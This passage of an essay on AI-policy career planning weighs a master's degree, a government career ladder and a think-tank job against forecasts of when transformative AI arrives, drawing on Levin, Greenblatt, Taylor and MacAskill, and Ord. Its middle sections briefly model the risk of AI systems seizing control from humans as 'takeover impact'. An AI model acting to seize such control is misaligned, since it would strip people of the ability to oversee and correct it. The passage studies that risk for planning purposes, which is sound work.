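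Several of Levin's other simplifications matter about as much as the survey. He counts the student's impact during the degree as zero. If interning, publishing or organising other students gave her 60% of the impact she would have had in the job, the two paths would tie. He also ends the benefit in 2036. If it lasted for the rest of her career, the degree would lose by 0.79 to 1 instead of 0.74 to 1. Some of the 15% that Greenblatt gives to the years before 2029 may fall before January 2027, too early for either path to affect. The two paths would tie only if 60% of that 15% fell before then.

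The degree does slightly better on the 23-year-old's dates. Her course would run from September 2027 to June 2029, and she could work for the eight months before it starts. By studying, she would miss two-thirds of the weight before 2029 and an eighth of the weight in 2029–32. On Levin's other assumptions, the degree would be worth 0.84 times as much as going without it.

Levin doesn't rule out getting a master's, though he is on a four-year leave from his own program and probably won't go back. He considers the degree a fairly flexible investment because it is quite useful if AI doesn't arrive before 2029. Research aimed at a late arrival is less flexible, because the researcher has to guess what AI and its developers will look like by then. He is also unsure whether people in AI safety are dividing their efforts very differently from what his weights imply.

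### The ladder against an outside job

A two-year degree is a small commitment compared with a whole policy career. The career is most valuable in the last period, after 2036, but that period made no difference to the comparison in Levin's example.

Suppose the 23-year-old could either pursue a government career or work as an analyst at a think tank. On the government path, her effectiveness is 0.5 before 2029, while she is a student and then a new recruit, 1 in 2029–32, 3 in 2033–36, and 10 after 2036, when she reaches a senior post. As an analyst, it is 1 before 2029, 2 in 2029–32, 2.5 in 2033–36, and 3 after that. These figures are illustrative, not taken from a survey or study, and assume that the government career is less effective until 2033 and more effective afterward.

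| | Before 2029 | 2029–32 | 2033–36 | After 2036 | Weighted average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Leverage-adjusted weight | 44% | 24% | 19% | 13% | |
| Ladder | 0.5 | 1 | 3 | 10 | 2.33 |
| Analyst | 1 | 2 | 2.5 | 3 | 1.79 |

The ladder has the higher total, 2.33 to 1.79, although the person on it does half as much as the analyst in the years with the most weight. The late period has only 13% of the weight, but it supplies more than half of the ladder's total, because 13% of 10 is 1.3.

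That late contribution is also the most doubtful part of the sum, because officials may have little left to decide by then. If work after 2036 counted for nothing, the ladder would score 1.04 and the analyst 1.40. The result changes as the late period loses value:

| Value of work after 2036, compared with the assumption above | Ladder | Analyst |
|---|---|---|
| In full | 2.33 | 1.79 |
| Half | 1.69 | 1.60 |
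| A quarter | 1.36 | 1.50 |
| Nothing | 1.04 | 1.40 |

The two paths tie when late work is worth about 40% of its assumed value. So the choice between the ladder and the analyst path depends mostly on the value of work in the late 2030s and after, and there is less evidence for that assumption than for any other in the calculation. The weights for the 2020s matter much less. If late work counted in full, the ladder would still win narrowly even if work before 2029 had ten times the leverage of work in 2029–36, instead of three times. If late work counted for nothing, the analyst path would win whatever the early leverage was.

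She could also express the 40% as a share of decisions. Greenblatt puts 40% of decision importance after 2036. If she keeps Levin's leverage and scales up the earlier periods to make up the difference, the ladder loses once she puts less than about 21% of decision importance after 2036. If she ignores leverage and uses Greenblatt's shares alone, the ladder wins as long as late work has more than 8% of its assumed value. Someone who rejects Levin's leverage figures should therefore be much more favourable to the ladder and slightly more favourable to the master's.

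She needs to avoid discounting the late period more than once. Greenblatt's 40% may already allow for the possibility that few human decisions remain by then, and Levin's factor of a third already reduces the value of work if AI arrives late. If she also multiplies by her own doubts about the role of government, she may be counting the same worry two or three times. The safest approach is to write down what the 40% and the third already include before reducing them further.

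The senior post is also uncertain. Suppose that without it she would stay at an effectiveness of 3 after 2036, the same as the analyst. If late work counts in full, the ladder is better only if she has at least a 40% chance of reaching the senior post. If late work counts for less, the ladder is better when the fraction of its assumed value that she gives late work, multiplied by her chance of reaching the post, is more than 0.40. A person who gives late work 70% of its assumed value and herself a 50% chance of promotion gets 0.35 and should prefer the analyst's job, although she would still have chosen the ladder if she had only one of these doubts.

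However, an effectiveness of 10 may be too low for a senior post. It is twenty times her starting effectiveness on the ladder, whereas Levin's 2022 guess of four promotions, each tripling a person's impact, implies a factor of 81, and Todd's reply allowed for a factor of 100. If a senior official's effectiveness were 20 on the scale in the table, the ladder would be the better choice whenever late work kept more than about 17% of its assumed value. But Levin and Todd were guessing, and neither had measured how much a senior official achieves.

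### What the calculation leaves out

The formula has no term for harm. A person who rises to a position of authority can help to pass a bad law or give a reckless company political cover. A 21% chance that the 23-year-old's effectiveness after 2036 would be minus 10 instead of 10 would cancel the ladder's advantage. Analysts can do harm too, but the senior official has over three times the analyst's effectiveness in the table, so her mistakes would presumably do more harm.

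Personal fit can easily outweigh the difference between the paths. The ladder's lead in the table is 30%, so the analyst's job would be equally good if it suited her 30% better than the illustrative figures assume. People differ by far more than that in how well they write, handle office politics or put up with bureaucracy. The 80,000 Hours adviser thought that for PhDs, too, a person's fit with a particular supervisor, research group and subject would usually matter more than their timeline. A commenter on *Whether you should do a PhD doesn't depend much on timelines* agreed that fit matters but thought this understated the effect of shorter timelines, which should raise the fit a PhD requires. The two views are compatible because the required fit depends on the forecast, but most people will be clearly above or below that level.

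The sum also includes everything she does in a post, not only her counterfactual effect, which is what she adds over the next applicant. The figure in the analyst's row should be lower if competition for junior think-tank jobs is fierce and the next applicant is nearly as good. The ladder's figure should fall by less if few people who understand AI are willing to spend fifteen years in a government department.

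Leverage also falls as a field gets more crowded. A commenter on *Aspiring AI safety researchers should ~argmax over AGI timelines* pointed out that one researcher in a field of 300 is probably more useful than one in a field of 1,500. Levin's factor of 3 for early work partly reflects how few people do it now, and it would fall if everyone who read his essay skipped graduate school to work on the years before 2029. The argmax post asks readers to consider whether the result would be predictably wrong if everyone followed its method. Delaney would have people in key government jobs concentrate on very early arrival dates and high-school students on later ones, even if they all agree about the probabilities.

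Someone who tries to change careers may never get the job. *Advice to pivot into AI safety is reasonably failure prone* models a person who takes a sabbatical to look for work in AI safety. The model includes how often offers arrive, how long she can afford to search, what she gives up each year while searching, and a discount rate for the approach of AGI. If offers arrive at random, once every two years on average, and she can afford to search for one year, her chance of success is about 39%. According to the post, this simple version is optimistic because it treats each application as independent, when a person rejected by one employer is more likely to be rejected by the next.

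This matters a good deal to Levin's example, in which the student who skips the degree starts work at once. With the leverage weights, a job search of a little over fourteen months would erase her advantage over the student who took the master's. The 23-year-old should therefore estimate how long it would take her to find the 2027 job, as well as how useful the job would be.

Some people also leave policy work. If 5% quit each year, about 60% would remain after ten years and about 40% after eighteen. Quitting reduces the ladder's lead over the analyst in roughly the same way as a lower value for late work. The lead shrinks faster if officials quit more often than analysts.

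Finally, the formula counts work only in the period when she does it, but policy work often takes years to have an effect. Toby Ord (2014), in *The timing of labour aimed at reducing existential risk*, made the related point that some work on threats to humanity's survival, such as setting the course for a new field, is worth more when people do it early, while other work is worth more later, when they can see the danger more clearly. A think-tank report from 2027 might shape a law that Congress passes in 2029. If all policy work took two years to affect a decision, the job would have no influence before 2029, and its head start would apply to 2029 and 2030 instead. On Levin's weights, those two years are worth 12.5, and the degree's 40% boost over the following six years is worth 13, so the degree would go from clearly behind to very slightly ahead. The urgency in Levin's example therefore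 applies mostly to work that can change a decision within months, such as briefing an official on a bill already before Congress, and much less to work that contributes to later laws.

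## Which arrival dates to plan for, and the value of keeping options open

The master's degree came out worse in Levin's example because he assumed that work has three times as much leverage if AI arrives before 2029. Accepting that factor means planning mainly for early dates, even if a late arrival seems more likely. Several people who worry about AI as much as Levin does think this goes too far, at least for someone at the start of a career.

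### The case for acting as if AI comes early

Greenblatt, whose guesses about decision importance Levin used, thinks most people working on AI risk should focus on short timelines. He gives about even odds of automated AI research within five years, which would not settle the choice by itself. Like Levin, he thinks work aimed at early dates has more leverage, because few people do it and it is easier to target well. Someone drafting a bill for 2028 knows which companies it must cover and roughly who will vote on it, but nobody knows either for 2040. He also expects people to think more clearly about near events than about distant ones.

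Greenblatt adds that an early arrival is more dangerous, and that most kinds of work achieve more when the danger is greater. He admits that this depends on his views about the size of the risk and about which measures work best. A 40% chance of catastrophe leaves far more room for reduction than a 5% chance, which can fall by at most five percentage points. But a risk can also be high because nobody can do much about it. If a company automated its research next spring with no method for controlling the resulting AI, a new think-tank analyst would probably make little difference.

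### What survival would be worth at different dates

Mia Taylor and William MacAskill accept some of these points in their January 2026 note for Forethought, but they object that people who argue about timelines usually ask only how much risk they could remove, not how good the future would be if they succeeded. They compare three dates by which companies might fully automate AI research.

- **2027.** One of today's leading American companies very likely builds transformative AI. Better software drives most of the progress, which is rapid. Governments have adopted little AI, no binding treaty exists, and philanthropists have more money than they can usefully spend in the time left.
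- **2035.** The United States probably still leads, but China might. Other companies, or a government project, may have overtaken today's leaders. Officials have had a decade to get used to AI at least as good as today's, and progress after automation is probably slower than in the 2027 case.
- **2045.** China and the United States are about equally likely to lead. AI has been part of the economy for years, and people may have time to put large numbers of human-level AI systems to work on safety before anything more powerful exists.

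A person can affect these futures in two ways. She can lower the chance of AI systems seizing control from humans, which Taylor and MacAskill call takeover impact. They calculate it by multiplying the reduction in risk by the value of the future if humans keep control. She can also improve the future in which humans keep control, for instance by helping to prevent a coup carried out with AI. They call this trajectory impact, and calculate it by multiplying the improvement by the chance that no takeover happens.

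To compare the value of the future at the three dates, each of them guessed the chance that four things go right, assuming no AI takeover, and multiplied the guesses:

| What has to go right | Taylor: 2027 | 2035 | 2045 | MacAskill: 2027 | 2035 | 2045 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No group of under 20 people controls nearly everything | 76% | 80% | 75% | 80.1% | 86.5% | 80.1% |
| No other global catastrophe | 97% | 96% | 95% | 98.5% | 97% | 95.5% |
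| People with good enough values have power | 57% | 65% | 55% | 16% | 19.5% | 13.7% |
| They don't go wrong in refining or combining their values | 50% | 55% | 40% | 34.5% | 41.6% | 40.1% |
| Product, as published | 0.21 | 0.27 | 0.14 | 0.044 | 0.068 | 0.043 |

MacAskill is far gloomier than Taylor about all three dates, but both rate 2035 highest. Taylor's future is worth 29% more if automation comes in 2035 than in 2027, and MacAskill's is worth 54% more. These are the figures behind the 30–50% that the calculation in the previous section used. (Taylor's four guesses for 2045 actually multiply to about 0.16, so her 2035 future is worth about 75% more than her 2045 one, and not 93% more as published.)

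Most of the gain from a 2035 arrival over a 2027 one comes from the two rows about values. Without them, the 2035 future would be worth only 4% more than the 2027 one on Taylor's figures and 6% more on MacAskill's. Taylor calls her numbers in both rows "illegible guesses". The row that directly measures extreme concentration of power changes the total by only 5–8%. Taylor and MacAskill still name it as the main thing that makes an early arrival worse, and they may be right, because they also let milder concentration lower their figures for values.

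Taylor explains that row in more detail than the others. She considers the chance that one country gains a decisive strategic advantage, a lead so large that no rival could resist it. If automation comes in 2027, she gives the United States an 85% chance of such a lead and, if it gets one, a 22% chance of a coup there. She gives China a 10% chance of such a lead and, if it gets one, about a 50% chance that a handful of people end up in control. The combined risk is about 24%. For 2035 the total is still about 20%, but three-quarters of it comes from China, compared with about a fifth for 2027.

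A future American official could do far more to prevent a coup in Washington than in Beijing, and on Taylor's figures the American part of the coup risk falls from about 19 percentage points if transformative AI arrives in 2027 to under 6 if it arrives in 2035. Taylor and MacAskill recommend that people working on trajectory impact plan for later dates, around 2045. But if the official could remove the same fraction of the American risk in 2027 as in 2035, her work on coups would be worth more in 2027, unless the chance of avoiding an AI takeover were nearly three times as high in 2035.

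Their general reason for recommending later dates is that humans are more likely to avoid a takeover if AI comes late. Safety research will have had longer to grow, and slower progress would give institutions more time to react. They see one strong consideration on the other side, which is that an early AI would probably be trained on human writing, as today's AI is, and this may make it unusually easy to align. They don't know whether people could do more to improve the future if AI comes early or if it comes late. Researchers will understand the problems better in 2045, but the AI safety community is now close to the leading companies, and might have much less access to a government project or a Chinese one.

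That worry about access concerns the community as a whole, but it is also a reason for some people to start working their way up in government. Someone who had spent the intervening years in the department running the project would be better placed than colleagues outside it. Taylor and MacAskill similarly argue that backing candidates for state or junior national offices is worth more if AI comes in 2035 or 2045, because those offices can lead to more powerful ones.

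By Taylor and MacAskill's figures, someone working on takeover who could cut the risk by one percentage point if transformative AI arrives in 2035 should favour planning for 2027 only if she could cut it by more than about 1.3 to 1.5 points in that case. They find it plausible that researchers and policymakers who know the field well and can do direct work immediately would meet that threshold. Funders probably wouldn't, because new projects can't absorb tens of billions of dollars in a year, so Taylor and MacAskill advise them to plan for dates closer to 2035. These comparisons don't include how likely each date is, so each person has to factor that in herself.

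The 23-year-old belongs to neither group. By the end of 2027 she would have spent eleven months in her first job, or one term on her course. To justify planning for that date, she would have to reduce risk more in those months than she could in 2035 with eight years' experience. That is possible if the field is small enough and the timing is right, but Taylor and MacAskill lean towards short timelines because some people can already do the work, and that reason doesn't apply to her yet.

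They ask readers not to rely on the numbers, because the note is rough research and they are less confident than usual in its methods and conclusions. They began by expecting longer timelines to look better, but changed their minds after considering how much more power China might have by then. They write that making the estimates "on a different day" could easily have ranked the short timeline highest. A gain of 30–50% would change few decisions anyway, since people's estimates of leverage differ by a factor of three. They mainly want readers to learn that the value of success also depends on when transformative AI arrives.

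### Work that needs years to pay off

In a 2014 essay on the timing of work for the Global Priorities Project, an effective altruism research group, Toby Ord described an effect that favours waiting. He called it nearsightedness, meaning that the further off a danger is, the harder it is to see how likely it is and what would help. A person who spends ten years on one approach to AI safety might discover that the real danger lay elsewhere, or that ordinary AI researchers would have solved her problem without her. Ord thought that specific research done in 2014 could easily have less than a tenth of the value of the same research done later.

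Other effects favour starting early. A movement heading in the wrong direction gains most from an early correction. Education at the start of a career is useful for longer. Ord thought an early hour spent recruiting others could well produce a hundred later hours of work. Some tasks also consist of stages that must be done in order, so adding people doesn't shorten them. He was least certain of this last effect, which he called serial depth, because the business examples he knew had lead times of a couple of years at most.

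Climbing the policy ladder looks like a strong example of both education and serial depth. Ord counted political influence among the resources that hold their value best, because people who have it can apply it to whatever turns out to matter. But he was writing when AI experts gave a median date of 2040 for roughly human-level AI. He also expected the best career advice to change as that date approached, from building the movement, to gathering flexible resources, to specialist work on the problem itself. If AI research will be automated by 2030, the specialist stage has already begun, and newcomers have little time to use any influence they gain.

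In *Broad Timelines* (March 2026), Ord argues that most people should spread their probabilities over a wide range of arrival dates instead of holding short or long timelines, because well-informed experts disagree and their individual forecasts are wide. His median for transformative AI is 2038, and his 80% range runs from three years to a hundred years away. He defines transformative AI as AI that could take over the world if it were misaligned and that is doubling the speed of scientific and technological progress.

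Even Kokotajlo, who is known for predicting early dates, had a forecast at the time that covered a wide range. Ord calculated that it implied a 28% chance of transformative AI arriving in the current presidential term, 35% in the next, 13% in the one after and 24% later still. Someone who planned only for the next term, the most likely one, would be ignoring 65% of the probability.

The world will also be different in each of those terms. Ord suggests that by 2035, American export controls may have backfired by pushing China to build a better chip industry, unemployment may have changed what voters want from AI policy, and people who warned about AI may have lost credibility after years without a disaster. He concludes that people planning for late dates should depend less on the officials and companies that matter today, and be less willing to compromise their own values to please them.

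Slow projects can still be worth starting under a forecast like Ord's. He puts about a 20% chance on transformative AI within five years, so a book that needs five years to have an effect keeps about 80% of its expected value. He lists rising through the ranks of government among the things that can be very valuable after some years. If someone's best option would take five to ten years to have an effect, he guesses it would still be their best about half the time after accounting for timelines, because the best option is often several times better than the second best.

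The 23-year-old would advance more slowly than that. If the median arrival date is 2038, a post she reaches in 2039 would keep a little under half its expected value. Ord also accepts an extra multiplier for work done now. If that multiplier were 3, as in Levin's example, a plan that kept half its value would have to be more than six times as good as the best thing she could do now to be the better choice.

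Ord thinks that differences of this size exist. In his July interview with Wiblin (2026), *Toby Ord on where AGI timelines go wrong*, he rejected blanket advice to work only on projects that pay off within a year or two. According to Wiblin's summary, a five-year project might lose 20% or even 50% of its value because AI could arrive first, but this would hardly matter if the project otherwise had 10 or 100 times the impact, and senior government careers are among the things that take years to build. These multiples are hypothetical. The senior post in the previous section's illustration was a little over three times as effective as the analyst's job, so an ordinary career ladder would not reach them, though the career of a person with a rare chance of reaching the top might.

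Ord's late median rests on several doubts about current trends. AI keeps mastering benchmarks, but nobody knows how many layers of ability remain. Some of the recent growth in computing power came from moving existing chips over to AI, which companies can't do indefinitely. The biggest recent gains have come in mathematics and coding, where a program can attempt a problem, check the answer and try again. To learn to run a profitable café the same way, a system would first have to run many cafés that lost money. Ord nevertheless told Wiblin that he couldn't rule out transformative AI within nine months, and he said this before METR's report from inside Anthropic led other forecasters to move their dates earlier.

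In a reply to *Broad Timelines*, Greenblatt agreed with many of its points but still thought most people should focus on short timelines. Part of his reason was that work aimed at an early arrival transfers fairly well and usually does little harm if AI comes late, while work aimed at a late arrival transfers less well to an early one. This is plausible for policy. A staffer who helps draft an AI bill in 2028 will still know the committee and the subject in 2036, whereas a student who starts a six-year PhD in 2027 will have little to offer an official in 2029.

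The transfer has limits, though. One reader objected that AI companies themselves cite a possible early arrival to justify building more powerful systems, arguing that careful people should be in the lead. Another replied that Greenblatt wasn't addressing company employees. Ord's worry about credibility also applies. An advocate who spent 2027 telling lawmakers that superintelligence would arrive by 2029 would find them harder to persuade in 2032. Taylor and MacAskill agree with Greenblatt that people who work on an early arrival build up a community that can turn to other problems later, but they add that delaying some of the work for late dates has drawbacks.

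Greenblatt was most sympathetic to a different objection. If a large share of the work should go into making the future better, beyond preventing catastrophe, and if that work has more leverage when AI comes late, then many people should plan for late dates. He accepted neither claim, but he was very uncertain. Someone who accepted both could share all his forecasts and still have reason to disagree with him about careers.

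### What a policy career keeps if AI comes late

A choice has option value if it keeps good later choices available in case the forecasts prove wrong. Instead of choosing only the degree or only the job, the 23-year-old could take the job in January 2027, watch what happens to AI, and start the degree in autumn 2029 if transformative AI looks likely to arrive late by then.

Suppose she thinks early and late arrival are equally likely. Her payoffs below are illustrative, chosen so that the plans tie if she learns nothing.

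| Plan | If AI comes early | If AI comes late | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Keep the job throughout | 10 | 10 | 10 |
| Degree in 2027 | 4 | 16 | 10 |
| Job, then degree in 2029 regardless | 5 | 15 | 10 |
| Job, then decide with perfect knowledge | 10 | 15 | 12.5 |

The freedom to decide in 2029 is worth 2.5 units if she knows the answer by then. That freedom is worth 1 unit if the evidence in 2029 points the right way only 70% of the time, and nothing if the evidence is no better than a coin toss, in which case she might as well pick a plan now.

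Ord thinks uncertainty about when transformative AI will arrive is very unlikely to clear up until the technology is almost here, and he warns governments not to wait for clarity. Events around the start of 2026 support this view. Wiblin (2026) reports in *What the hell happened with AGI timelines in 2026?* that many AI experts had longer timelines around then than a year earlier, and that opinion was already swinging back by the time he published a video explaining why. The programmer Andrej Karpathy dismissed AI agents as "slop" in October 2025 and reversed his view two months later. A 23-year-old choosing a degree based on expert opinion could have changed her mind twice within one application cycle.

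She will learn something as time passes, even if no expert tells her anything useful. If no Automated Coder has arrived by January 2030, and she has no other reason to change Halstead's forecast, the chance that it arrives after January 2035 rises from 20% to 50%. So a job she can leave in 2029 or 2030 is worth more than one that ties her up until 2035.

The value of the option also depends on what she has built by then. Knowledge of how a bill becomes law and how an agency turns it into rules would still be useful in 2040, as would contacts who return her calls and a reputation for sound advice. If AI progress stalled, she could use all of this in pandemic preparedness or another field.

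Some of it may outlast the arrival of AI. Ord compared a new superintelligence to a brilliant graduate, who would be the best applicant for any entry-level job but would lack the experience, relationships and trust that senior work needs. He thought acquiring them might take from six months to twenty years, depending on the job. Todd similarly expects social skills and judgement in messy situations to stay valuable. If they are right, AI would compete first for the memo-writing and research that junior policy staff do, and the 23-year-old would have good reason to seek posts where she deals with people early on.

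Several common steps in a policy career close options:

- **Party affiliation.** Someone who joins a Republican or Democratic office will find it hard to work for the other side later, so she is partly betting on who will hold power when the important decisions come. On the forecast that Ord drew from Kokotajlo, those decisions could fall under this president, the next one or the one after. A civil servant avoids that bet, but loses the chance of an appointee's influence if the right side wins.
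- **Narrow credentials.** A doctorate on the present export controls would be worth much less if China built its own chips by 2035. A degree in law, economics or public policy is less useful at first to an office that needs an expert on chips, but the holder can move to a new subject. This is Ord's nearsightedness again: the specialist has to guess today which part of the problem will matter.
- **Years in a junior post.** Three years spent processing grants or answering constituents' letters can't be had back, and they may teach her little about AI. They are worth most if they bring a promotion, which pays off only if AI comes late. The same three years in an office that handles AI would leave her with something to use at either date.
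- **Public predictions.** Advocates and think-tank analysts avoid party labels and slow promotions more easily than officials do, but they leave a record. Strong public claims about dates or about particular companies can follow a person into a job interview with an agency that regulates them.

To address these, she could choose an employer that works with both parties, study a broad subject and write about AI within it, or ask before accepting a job how soon she could change teams. Levin's leave from his master's programme also keeps an option open, which would be valuable if AI progress slowed.

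Keeping options open can also limit a person's influence, because someone who avoids every political party, specialism and public position may never be the one an official calls when a decision is due. Her influence only matters if she eventually uses it, and if transformative AI arrives early, she would have to use it soon.

### One person's bet and a community's portfolio

Todd thinks the date to plan for depends on a person's career stage. In his May 2026 interview with Qureshi, he set out three scenarios for when AI will outperform humans at most tasks, ranging from AGI by 2029 to a plateau in AI progress that lasts for decades. He doesn't think everyone needs to plan for the earliest.

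A rough calculation shows how two people with the same forecast can have reason to plan for different dates because they are at different career stages. Suppose a senior official and a graduate both think transformative AI has a 30% chance of arriving in 2028, 30% in 2035 and 40% in 2045. The official would have an influence of 10 in 2028 and 2035 but will have retired by 2045. The graduate would have an influence of 1 in 2028, 4 in 2035 and 10 in 2045. Multiplying influence by probability gives 3, 3 and 0 for the official, and 0.3, 1.2 and 4 for the graduate. The graduate should therefore plan mostly for 2045, while the official has no reason to plan for it.

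If Levin's leverage weights are right, early work counts for three times as much and late work for a third as much. The official's numbers become 9, 3 and 0, which makes an early bet even better for her. The graduate's become 0.9, 1.2 and 1.3, nearly a tie. So an experienced official can act on Todd's advice without settling the argument about leverage, but a graduate can't. The graduate might do better to choose between dates that look equally good based on her fit for the work or the options it leaves open.

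Campos, who expected AGI before 2030, argued that funders should hedge across possible arrival dates while each person should plan for one. Ord, whose forecast is wider, similarly told Wiblin that governments and the AI safety community should make sure somebody is working on each plausible period, but that individuals don't each have to cover them all. People who can achieve something now should keep at it, and those with a rare chance to spend a decade building an institution or gaining influence shouldn't give it up because AI might arrive first.

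The difference arises partly because one person can't be both a trusted Republican and a trusted Democrat, or study full time while drafting a bill, whereas a community can have members in both parties, with some at university and others in Congress. It also arises because returns diminish. The tenth person preparing emergency plans for 2028 probably adds less than the first person preparing an agency for 2040, even if 2028 is more likely. Ord compares the situation to that of a town beside a volcano that might erupt next year or in ten years. The town needs an evacuation plan in case the volcano erupts soon and earthworks to divert the lava in case it erupts later, and different people can work on each.

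This reasoning requires knowing what everyone else is doing, and nobody seems to know. Ord suspects that people working on AI risk are hedging heavily against an early arrival, and may even be betting on one, because he hears many more appeals for work aimed at early dates. He admits that the full portfolio is hard to see. He thinks governments make the opposite mistake and give early dates far too little attention. A commenter on his essay disagreed about the community, writing that much research on problems other than alignment assumes there will be plenty of time, and that almost none of it asks how to solve those problems if there isn't. Both may be right, because people can call for urgent work far more often than they do it.

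The 23-year-old's own forecast therefore doesn't settle her choice. She could expect automated research by 2029 and still reasonably start a slow government career, if hundreds of people were already competing for the fast jobs and few who understood AI were entering the departments. By the same reasoning, someone who expects AI in 2045 could reasonably take a job in Congress next month. Before deciding, either of them could ask people who hire for both kinds of work how many good applicants they get, which would probably be more useful than another forecast.

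Ord also thinks fear of regret distorts these choices. People imagine how foolish they would feel if AI made years of work obsolete, and choose the plan that avoids that feeling, even though a plan that is right on average can still fail. Fear of regret can mislead a person in either direction, since she might also regret skipping the degree if AI came late. But some of the costs of guessing wrong are real and fall on her alone. A community whose members plan for many different dates can absorb one person's wrong guess, while she still has the tuition debt or the gap in her qualifications. She can reasonably weigh those costs, as long as she treats them as costs to herself and not as evidence about which plan would do more good.

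## How soon a newcomer to government can have influence

In the earlier illustration, the 23-year-old would be half as effective as an analyst until 2033 if she joined the government. That assumption reflects the first premise of the case against working up through government, that influence comes only after years of promotion. The premise fits some government jobs much better than others. Several of the people who designed the 2022 US chip controls had joined the administration less than two years earlier.

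### Authority and influence

Formal authority is the power to make a binding decision, such as signing a rule, granting a licence or spending a budget. It rises steeply with rank. 80,000 Hours once divided the federal government's discretionary budget among its employees by seniority. This came to $4.6 million a year for each of the 370,000 employees in Washington, and $142 million for each of the 12,000 senior executives and political appointees. The method counts the same money several times, and the charity guessed that it overstates the power of junior staff and understates that of senior staff. In a very simple model of promotion, a Washington employee would spend 6% of her career in the Senior Executive Service, the top tier of the civil service. That is a little over two years of a forty-year career, and most people never reach that tier.

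Someone without the authority to sign a rule can still write it. According to former officials in The Wire China's *Walling Off China* (2025), the hardest part of export controls is getting the technical limits right. A Cabinet secretary needs somebody to tell her what a chip just below the limit can do, and whoever proposes the number has settled much of the policy. Senior officials don't always get their way, either. In 2023, according to one of the magazine's sources, the Commerce Department under Gina Raimondo proposed letting Nvidia keep selling China a chip "basically equivalent" to one designed to stay under the first limits. Three other agencies and the White House rejected the idea.

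Specialists who brief elected officials also have influence, because the officials choose among the options they describe. A junior person usually gets into those conversations by commenting on draft reports and joining working groups until colleagues start to ask for her. Much of what she achieves may be invisible. Mid-level and senior employees told 80,000 Hours, which hadn't checked their stories, that they more often did good by stopping unintentionally harmful policies than by making something remarkable happen.

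Influence of this kind lasts only while someone senior is listening. In 2025, the Trump administration drafted controls on chip-design software without involving the staff of the Bureau of Industry and Security, which is in charge of export controls. Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, argued directly to the president for selling chips to China. An expert at the bureau that year could have understood AI chips better than any colleague and still had no effect on policy.

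### From the first day to the first decision

Evidence on how long newcomers wait for influence comes mostly from individual cases, though recruiters add some information about how fast people can get in. One recruiter, the Horizon Institute for Public Service, places technical and policy experts in federal offices. It used its June 2026 *Who's doing what on AI security in the US government?* to announce a fellowship with an accelerated timetable.

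| Route | Evidence | Time from entry to a real decision | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| White House staff hired as experts | Analysts who had joined by 2021 had Biden's approval for the chip controls by early 2022 | About a year | The Wire China |
| Adviser in a new administration | Dean Ball was a lead writer of Trump's AI Action Plan, published in July 2025 | Six months at most | The Wire China |
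| Congressional staff | Lawmakers rely on staff they trust, but committee staff do more of the drafting | No figure; depends on whether a bill is moving | 80,000 Hours |
| State government | States act much faster than Washington, and fewer people compete for the jobs | No figure; probably shorter than in Congress | 80,000 Hours |
| Expert on a temporary placement | Placements begin as soon as possible | Quick entry; time to influence unknown | Horizon |
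| Entry-level civil service | Senior roles usually take a long time to reach | Many years | 80,000 Hours |

The people in the two fastest rows already knew their subject. The analysts behind the chip controls had published on semiconductors or run research on AI and national security before they joined, so the year in the table leaves out most of their preparation. Ball's six months is an upper limit, because the administration was only six months old when the plan came out. He left a month later, so his time in the job was also short.

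People who know government careers disagreed about how quickly newcomers are promoted. Some told 80,000 Hours that ambitious people working on AI would reach influential roles much faster than usual. Others said that promotion in government is slower than elsewhere because it depends less on merit. Both could be right if AI specialists move up quickly in the few offices that want them and slowly everywhere else.

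Congress may be the easiest of these routes to enter for someone without a track record. A staffer in a member's personal office covers several subjects, and if nobody else there understands AI, she can become the member's adviser on it within weeks. A job on a winning campaign can lead to such a post, and the members elected in November 2026 need staff in January 2027, when the 23-year-old could start work. Her advice would still have little effect if her member sat on committees that don't handle AI or if no AI bill came up for a vote.

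### Becoming an expert in twelve months

The August 2026 writer who had seen newcomers become top experts within twelve months thought they were smart but not geniuses. The writer attributed their speed to policy being made up of many small problems. Some are so new that nobody has more than a couple of years' head start, and some are so narrow that a person can read nearly everything written about them in a few months.

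The explanation is plausible because responsibilities in Washington keep moving to people who haven't held them before. Horizon notes that in June 2026 the Treasury was given a leading role in using AI to find and fix software flaws, though it had very little to do with AI policy six months earlier. No official there could have had ten years' experience of that job. But Horizon recruits for such posts, so it has some interest in describing the openings as plentiful.

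The claim lacks a denominator, the number of people who tried. The writer recommends studying people who rose unusually fast, but this misses those who worked just as hard without gaining influence. Suppose 100 people each spend a year on a narrow question and ten end up shaping a decision. All ten published their work and wrote to officials they had never met. If 72 of the other ninety did the same, the success rate among people with those habits is 10 in 82, or 12%, compared with 10% for the whole group. Someone who interviewed only the ten would wrongly conclude that these habits explained their success.

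The role of timing is easy to miss for the same reason. Someone who chose AI and hacking in 2025 would have looked brilliant by the summer of 2026, while someone who put the same effort into a subject that never reached the agenda would not. A narrower question is faster to master, but it increases this risk because any decision is less likely to depend on it. Some apparent newcomers also have years of legal, engineering or Hill experience that the twelve months don't include.

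The claim is good evidence that a newcomer can gain influence within a year, but almost no evidence of how often that happens. A fair test would follow everyone who started in the same year, including those who gave up, and fellowship records come closest to that. The writer partly concedes the point by telling readers that they are not the fast risers and should look for their own advantages.

### Do early decisions bind later ones?

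A junior person's influence is worth more if the decisions she works on shape later ones. 80,000 Hours made this argument in its 2019 guide, where it expected choices made at the time to create path dependencies, making some later choices easier and others harder. This could happen in three ways. Officials who have used a legal power once find it easier to use again. An office set up early already has a budget and agreements with companies when a crisis comes. And the people who did the early work know how to do the later work.

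If the argument is right, a sentence that a staffer writes into a bill in 2028 could still matter in 2036. Mistakes would last too, and 80,000 Hours warns that reversing a harmful policy is much harder than correcting a misguided think-tank report. The three best-known American decisions on AI from 2022 and 2023 are a test of the argument, but a biased one, because people remember them for being large.

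### The chip export controls of October 2022

On 7 October 2022, the Biden administration cut China off from the most advanced AI chips and much of the equipment for making them. *Choking off China's Access to the Future of AI* (2022), a paper from the Washington think tank CSIS, called this a landmark in US-China relations.

The Wire China traces the plan to two groups outside the executive branch. Jason Matheny ran the Center for Security and Emerging Technology, a think tank at Georgetown University, where Ben Buchanan, Tarun Chhabra and Saif Khan co-wrote reports on controlling the flow of chips. Chris McGuire led research at a commission that Congress had set up to study AI and national security. By 2021 all five had joined the administration. They were told to start on controls for chipmaking equipment as early as the transition, and Jake Sullivan, the national security adviser, backed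 them. Several former officials described Chhabra as a key architect of the plan, which required him to win the cooperation of four departments.

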